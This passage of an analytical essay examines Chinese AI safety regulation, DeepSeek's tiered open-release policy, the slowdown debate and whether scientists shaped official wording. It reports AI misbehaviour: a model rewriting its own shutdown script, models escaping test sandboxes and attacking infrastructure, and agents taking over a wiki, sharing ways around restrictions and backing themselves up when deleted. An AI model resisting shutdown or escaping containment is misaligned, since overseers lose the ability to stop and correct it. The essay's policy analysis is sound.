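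Enforcement depends on where people use the agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit and can require companies to register agents, test them and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and office work, companies assess themselves, report information and follow the rules of the platforms that distribute their products. The website agent would probably fall into this second group. Recalls would also be of little use for open-weight models.

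Even in the sensitive sectors, regulators must act under existing laws and standards, and the guidelines contain no fines. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the guidelines as "high-level opinions". However, the agencies support mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, the media and public security, which could turn some of the guidelines' aims into duties if they appear. The agencies also want to explore a platform where developers register agents and give them digital identities. A register would help investigators trace a misbehaving agent to its developer, but it would not include copies that an agent made of itself without permission.

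### What is still missing, and what changed in late 2026

The scientists at the IDAIS meetings asked for registration of powerful models, tests against red lines, and independent approval before developers trained a dangerous model further. Chinese law does not require any of these to address loss of control. Under the AI ethics reviews introduced in April 2026, committees are to consider controllability, but they could judge it from a developer's description without running a test.

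Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China already has a way to hold back a model as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic restricted access to because of its hacking ability. This is partly right, because the CAC's assessment and registration of chatbots already gives it power over what reaches the public. But officials designed that process around services that could sway public opinion, and the 2023 Measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. An agent could escape during that development, before the company had anything to register.

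Broader legislation might fill the gap. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into such legislation. In November the economic planning agency described planned laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would probably have to comply. It also repeats a description of the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts to address AI that escapes human control. If the standards covered development, they could apply to models still in the laboratory. But the reports give neither a text nor a timetable, and the government had previously announced and then delayed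 a general AI law, in 2023.

Companies moved faster than legislators. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on "systemic risk" that names cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company will test every model it plans to release openly in all four areas, without the filters that protect its online service. It then places the model in one of three tiers in each area:

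- **L1:** the model is weaker than the best open-weight model available. DeepSeek may release it after ordinary safety evaluations.
- **L2:** it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. It needs a further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval.
- **L3:** it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

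An ethics committee must approve the open release of any model in the upper two tiers. The committee has at least seven members, from management and from teams including safety, legal affairs and products.

Testing a model without its provider's filters matters because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports on an evaluation that Concordia AI had published a week earlier. In it, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

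The tiers depend on what competitors have done, though, so if another company releases a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next one could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek also judges its own results, and 刘 doubts that such promises will always hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

Chinese officials may have had little influence on DeepSeek's policy. Its four risks are almost the same as the four singled out in the European Union's code of practice, and its description of loss of control closely resembles the code's. European rules apply to companies that offer models in the EU, so DeepSeek had a commercial reason to follow them. DeepSeek also took its red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory, which gives the laboratory a more direct link to company practice than any Chinese law provides.

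Other companies have become more careful. Ma Jingjing (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax withheld some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and offered them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. In testing, M4 had combined software flaws to escape an isolated environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. The article, in the state-run *Global Times*, calls the new limits "self-initiated". If so, they show that companies see a danger, but a company could drop them at will.

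### The case for putting development first

Many influential people in China don't want compulsory limits on frontier AI. One of them is Gao Wen, whose group warned in 2021 of a catastrophic intelligence explosion. He told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the *South China Morning Post*). Gao opposed restrictions that hold AI back "because of one concern or another", but made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives.

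That exception covers much of what the 2021 paper warned about, so Gao may have changed his mind less than the headline suggests. But it is hard to know which systems the exception applies to. Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, warned that even the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If he is right, applying Gao's restriction would require testing many systems to find the few it covers.

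At the same forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should decide the pace of AI, not a handful of chief executives. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and freedom to innovate. Taken literally, his proposal would go well beyond current Chinese rules, because regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers.

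Security officials make another argument for speed, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Most of the officials whose views The Economist reported in 2024 thought falling behind the United States was the bigger risk. Events since then have strengthened their case. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A country without comparable models might be unable to find the flaws in its own networks before an attacker did. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. Someone with that fear would put defence and content control ahead of tests for runaway models.

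The economic argument is that China will benefit from AI by using it widely, and soon. The agent guidelines implement the "AI plus" policy of spreading AI through the economy, and City News Service reports a goal of 70 per cent adoption in major industries by 2027. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di contrasts this practical approach with an American quest for machines that surpass people. On his account, strict rules for superintelligence would address a project that China isn't pursuing. That contrast looks weaker now, because *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

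Some Chinese experts also think that ordinary limits will keep agents under control. According to Geopolitechs, they say runaway scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access or shut it down. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if the agent can't get around them. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. MiniMax found a similar ability in M4. Neither case amounts to a lasting escape, but both show that the limits people set for a model may fail to contain it.

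### Is a slowdown a way to hold China back?

The most political objection is that foreigners who call for slower development want to preserve their lead. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) traces how the debate over slowing down developed after it reached China in mid-2026. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require deliberately slowing down. Chinese media covered these statements, but officials didn't respond publicly.

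Chinese officials did respond after 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of "pacing" AI. He wrote that America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". The order of events suggests that officials objected more to the measures against China than to slowing down, although Amodei's essay may just have been harder to ignore than the earlier statements.

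Chinese scholars developed the objection. In Chen Qingrui (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University says that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages or constrain other countries' development. Experts in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, argue that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. Both articles appeared in the *Global Times*, which had already taken a position, so they are poor evidence of how common these views are. The objection still has some force, because under Amodei's plan China would face new restrictions before it had any say in the rules.

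Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism in the wider technology and policy community, but not outright rejection. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In conversations, some influential people in AI policy said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and were interested in pacing as one response. These people may matter more than the editorials, but their names and numbers aren't public.

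Supporters of stronger safeguards can accept that Amodei's plan serves American interests and still reply that the danger is real. Chen Qingrui argues in the same article that declaring a winner in the AI race would not make shared risks disappear. If a Chinese model escaped, it could endanger people in China too. In London, Yao, Zhang and the other signatories requested a legal agreement. If it bound American and Chinese developers equally, it would remove much of the objection about containment, though each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

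In mid-November an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown. Four days later Donald Trump said that he and Xi, who had met in Shenzhen, had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

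## How can one tell whether the scientists produced the official wording?

Chinese officials draft policy in private, and no drafter of these texts is known to have explained publicly who suggested which phrase. Outsiders have to infer influence from the finished texts and the events around them. The scientists influenced a text if it would have been different without them. They might have affected its subject, by getting AI safety onto the agenda, or its wording, by supplying phrases and proposals that the drafters used. These two kinds of influence need separate evidence.

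### Four tests

Political scientists have the same problem whenever leaders make decisions in private. One of their methods is process tracing, in which a researcher asks what traces each possible cause would have left in a particular case and then looks for them. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, described four tests for such traces in a 1997 guide to research methods. The tests differ in how much a pass or a failure proves.

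An explanation that fails a *hoop test* is almost certainly wrong. For example, if Andrew Yao's speech inspired a clause, he must have given it before the drafters settled the clause. Passing this test is little evidence for the explanation, because many other things also happened earlier. Passing a *smoking-gun test* is much stronger evidence. If a dated memo from Xue Lan to the drafters contained an unusual phrase that appeared in their next draft, they would almost certainly have taken it from him. Failing to find such a memo is little evidence against the explanation, since these memos rarely become public.

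A *straw-in-the-wind test*, such as checking for a general similarity of tone, makes it only slightly more or less likely that the scientists produced the wording. A *doubly decisive test* would settle the question whatever the result. Complete minutes of the drafting meetings might do that for the 2024 Decision, but outsiders don't have them.

The tests differ in how many times more likely the evidence would be if the scientists had influenced the text than if they hadn't. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that they had influence. The phrase "early warning" might have an 80 per cent chance of appearing if they did and a 60 per cent chance if they didn't, since officials also use it about floods. Finding the phrase would raise the probability of influence only from 50 to 57 per cent. A memo might have a 10 per cent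 chance of becoming public if Xue supplied the phrase, and a 0.1 per cent chance of turning up, as a forgery or a coincidence, if he didn't. Finding the memo would raise the probability from 50 to 99 per cent, while not finding it would lower the probability only to 47 per cent.

Matching words are good evidence only when few other people would have used them. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and the 2021 norms of Xue's committee both contain a phrase about keeping AI "always under human control", which is almost distinctive enough. The match nearly proves that officials reused the committee's words, but it doesn't show that any member persuaded them of a danger.

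### Grading the three texts

The table applies five kinds of evidence to the 2024 Decision, the April 2025 readout and version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Timing is a hoop test. Matching words can range from a straw in the wind to a smoking gun, depending on how unusual they are. An interview or an official acknowledgement could be a smoking gun if it linked a particular person to a particular passage.

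A "weak" grade means the timing fits but the text could easily have been the same without the scientists. A "moderate" grade also requires documented participation and content that officials would probably not have written without expert help. A "strong" grade requires at least one smoking gun.

| Evidence | 2024 Decision | April 2025 readout | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented participation | Unnamed "scholars, and experts" commented on a draft | Zheng Nanning lectured; no known part for the seven scientists and scholars | Institutes, universities and companies contributed; no known part for the seven |
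| Timing | Fits the warnings of 2023 and early 2024, but probably not Yao's speech of July 2024 | Fits | Fits |
| Matching words | None specific to the scientists | "Early warning" and "public good", which have other possible sources | Self-copying and power seeking, which are also common in foreign research |
| Interviews | None known about the drafting | Dozens, but about CnAISDA | None known about the drafting |
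| Official acknowledgement | None | None | Organisations only |
| Grade | Weak | Weak | Moderate for technical experts in general; weak for the seven |

The clause in the 2024 Decision is too short for its wording to show much about who produced it. An official could write twelve characters about a regulatory system for AI safety without scientific advice. The scientists more plausibly helped put the subject on the agenda, though ChatGPT could have done that without them. The *People's Daily* article that came closest to their concerns adds little evidence of their influence. Singer and colleagues identify its writer as a senior official in Jiangsu province, so it shows how one provincial official understood the clause after the Central Committee had adopted it.

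The April 2025 readout gives researchers more wording to compare, but a longer text also produces more accidental resemblances. Its early-warning language is weak evidence of the scientists' influence, since the closest precedent is the Politburo's 2019 readout on emergency management. The evidence would be much stronger if Xi had asked for thresholds of dangerous capability, because flood planners don't use that concept.

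Framework 2.0 gets a higher grade because of its content. An official who knew only about data leaks and online rumours is unlikely to have described an AI that copies itself and seeks power. Somebody familiar with AI safety research must have contributed, directly or through something the drafters read. But that passage dates from version 1.0, which has no acknowledgements, so the list of contributors to version 2.0 is not evidence of where it came from. The list is more relevant to what version 2.0 added, such as sudden leaps in intelligence and circuit breakers, though many engineers at the contributing organisations could have suggested these ideas without Yao or Xue.

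### What analysts claim

Singer and colleagues have the most research behind their claim. Besides their interviews, they surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They conclude only that the April 2025 speech "suggests" the CnAISDA group "may be influencing the thinking of China's leadership". They also describe the group as a minority within Chinese AI policy. Whether its members could turn their new standing into domestic policy was "definitively unanswered" in June 2025.

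Their interviews are good evidence of how CnAISDA came about. But their account of the leadership's thinking relies mainly on public statements, including the readout and a March 2025 remark by Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, about AI "opening Pandora's box". Because they inferred the group's influence partly from the readout's wording, their conclusion can't serve as independent evidence of where that wording came from.

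ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor goes further, claiming that the thinking of Yao and Xue is "clearly" finding resonance at the top. The readout's resemblance to the Paris text doesn't justify that claim. The contributor is more careful in the rest of the essay, allowing that the session might not signal any significant change in policy and saying that actions will show whether the leaders are serious. A claim of resonance is also weaker than a claim of influence, since an idea can resonate with someone who already held it.

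Sheehan relies more on the order of events. He writes that, with many elite scientists warning of extreme risks, the Party and government "began issuing clearer and stronger statements on AI safety". The warnings had to come first if they shaped those statements, but that order alone doesn't prove they did. Sheehan also said it remained to be seen whether steps such as China's signature at the Bletchley summit reflected real concern or "geopolitical maneuvering".

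### A seat in global governance

One argument against the scientists' influence is that China wants a say in international rules and so has to discuss the risks that other governments discuss. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being cut out of international governance. Singer and colleagues think the same wish is behind the government's support for CnAISDA. They point out that "safety" comes before "development" in CnAISDA's English name and after it in the Chinese one, perhaps because its founders expected different audiences to care about different things. The motive also appears in material for domestic officials, such as the Party's study guide to the 2024 Decision.

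But in his study of the rules of 2021 to 2023, Sheehan found that being a world leader in AI governance was only a "nice-to-have". His evidence included conversations with people involved in Chinese policy and China's choice to start with recommendation algorithms, which received little attention in international debates. Diplomacy has probably mattered more since the Bletchley summit. It explains CnAISDA well, but it is a weaker explanation for Framework 2.0, which the CAC released mainly for a Chinese audience. Even where diplomacy was the motive, the scientists could still have had influence, because a government that wants to join an international discussion of extreme risks needs people who know the subject.

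### The Party's security doctrine and Chen Yixin's article

The Party also had its own reasons to worry about AI. Since 2014 Xi has promoted a "holistic approach to national security", which treats technology, the economy and culture as security matters alongside military threats. Officials following this doctrine would naturally add any powerful new technology to the list of dangers, as the 2024 Decision did with AI. The official English text of the Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) opens with a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", which is also standard Party language.

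Some Chinese writers explain the policy in these terms. An essay in the *People's Daily* in June 2026 called AI a key variable for national security, citing Xi's 2018 remark about potential risks. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), at a university school of Marxism in Chengdu, derive China's approach to AI safety from Xi's Global Security Initiative, a foreign-policy programme. Scholars in such schools are expected to explain policy through the leader's ideas, so their article is better evidence of how the Party likes to present the policy than of how officials arrived at it.

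The clearest example of official concern that doesn't depend on the scientists' warnings is an article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He didn't accuse anyone of using either against China.

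Chen's list has six risks, in a Chinese summary on the financial site JRJ:

- hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours and threaten the Party's ideology;
- faster and cheaper cyberattacks;
- espionage and leaks of data;
- foreign restrictions that keep advanced technology from other countries;
- strain on laws, ethics and social order;
- changes in warfare.

Loss of control isn't on the list. The nearest item is about the risk that outsiders could remotely take over the permissions that popular open-source agent tools, nicknamed "lobsters" in China, had on a user's device. That danger comes from hackers, whereas Yao fears a system that its own operators can't stop.

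Chen's proposed remedies are much closer to the scientists' than his worries are. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wanted a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, and new laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. Since a minister concerned with rumours, hackers and spies also asked for early warnings, the use of that phrase doesn't show that the wording came from the scientists.

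His article is also an example of open borrowing. In David Cowhig's English translation (2026), Chen begins with Xi's instructions on AI and then lists Xi's main ideas as nationwide mobilisation of resources, self-reliance and a focus on applications. Xinhua's English report of the April session, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), gives the same three points in the same order. Martin reports that Chen also called AI an "international public good", as Xi had at that session. Even if the phrase began in Xue's circle, an official who uses it now may simply be quoting Xi.

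Chen's list is also evidence that the security doctrine doesn't fully explain the official wording. The day after his article appeared, the CAC released version 3.0 of the Framework. Both texts came from officials committed to the same doctrine, but only the Framework treats loss of control as a core risk. The doctrine explains why officials want to regulate AI, but the Framework's account of AI that resists human control probably needed technical experts as well.

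### Regulators adding to their remit

Agencies can also gain from warning about a danger, because someone has to be given responsibility for managing it. Sheehan says Chinese ministries are always trying to get higher authorities to adopt their policies. Publishing the Framework through TC260 gave the CAC a claim to authority beyond online content. Chen's proposed platform and stronger security reviews would likewise give officials more responsibilities.

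This motive would also explain why official texts so often ask for "systems" and "mechanisms". Wording can spread the same way once leaders have used it, because a regulator who quotes a leader makes a proposal harder for rivals to oppose. ChinaTalk notes that the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted Xi's remarks from a study session two years earlier.

However, a regulator seeking more power could cite fraud, data leaks and political rumours, which are much easier to demonstrate than runaway AI. If the CAC only wanted a larger role, its drafters had little reason to write about AI systems that copy themselves, unless experts or foreign research had already made that danger seem credible.

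### Reaction to new models and incidents

Officials might simply have reacted to what AI could do. Singer and colleagues report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both the premier and Xi within weeks of the company's success in January 2025. The leaders therefore had a recent reason to think about AI before the April session, and direct contact with a developer of frontier models. ChinaTalk's contributor points out that the session came about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and that the 2018 session followed the Go program AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol by roughly the same interval. The contributor acknowledges that two cases could easily be a coincidence, but in both the leadership studied AI after a famous demonstration of it.

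The Ministry of State Security's reaction to an incident in 2026 shows how directly this can happen. Four days after Chen's article, Xinhua's website republished the ministry's warning about AI agents that had "hijacked" a website (2026). According to the ministry, agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June while carrying out test tasks. They posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. When administrators deleted pages, some agents posted warnings and others made backups. The ministry told users to strictly limit agents' permissions and to shut down any agents that exceeded them.

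This is much closer to loss of control than anything on Chen's list, and the ministry based its warning on the incident rather than on scientists' predictions. The ministry also had an obvious interest in criticising an American company, which it accused of failing to disclose the problem promptly. The Straits Times reported that in July escaped OpenAI agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate.

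These incidents came too late to explain the 2024 Decision, the April 2025 readout or Framework 2.0, so for those texts this explanation has to rely on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the laboratory tests then available. People also have to interpret incidents. If an agent disables its shutdown script, an engineer might see an ordinary bug, while someone who has read the 2021 paper from Gao Wen's group might see the start of something worse. Events and warnings could therefore both have contributed, with the scientists supplying an interpretation that the events made believable.

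### Leaders choosing experts who already agree

The hardest alternative to rule out is that leaders were already worried about AI and chose to honour, consult and promote scientists who shared their worries. Outsiders would then see that these scientists were close to power and that official texts resembled their views, and wrongly conclude that they had persuaded the leadership. ChinaTalk's contributor gives a good argument for this reading, writing that the Party chooses study-session lecturers to bring "exactly what Xi expects". Officials also choose advisory committee members and decide whose commentaries to publish.

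Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. If the leaders had wanted a lecturer who shared a strong fear of losing control, Yao and Zeng Yi would have been more obvious choices than Zheng. If the leaders were worried before they met the scientists, they must have got the idea from someone, perhaps a foreign visitor such as Henry Kissinger, their own officials or the press.

To decide between the two explanations, a researcher would need to know what leaders thought before they heard from the scientists. Premier Li Qiang's statement in January 2024 that human control was a red line fits both explanations. It came two months before the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, but three months after Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed the first IDAIS statement.

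If the Party published Xi's full speech from April 2025 and it discussed AI copying itself or thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the case that the scientists produced the official wording would become much stronger. That case would become weaker if the speech's only examples were telephone fraud and leaked data. For the Framework, the most useful evidence would be a drafter's account of who first proposed the passage on self-copying and what that person had been reading.
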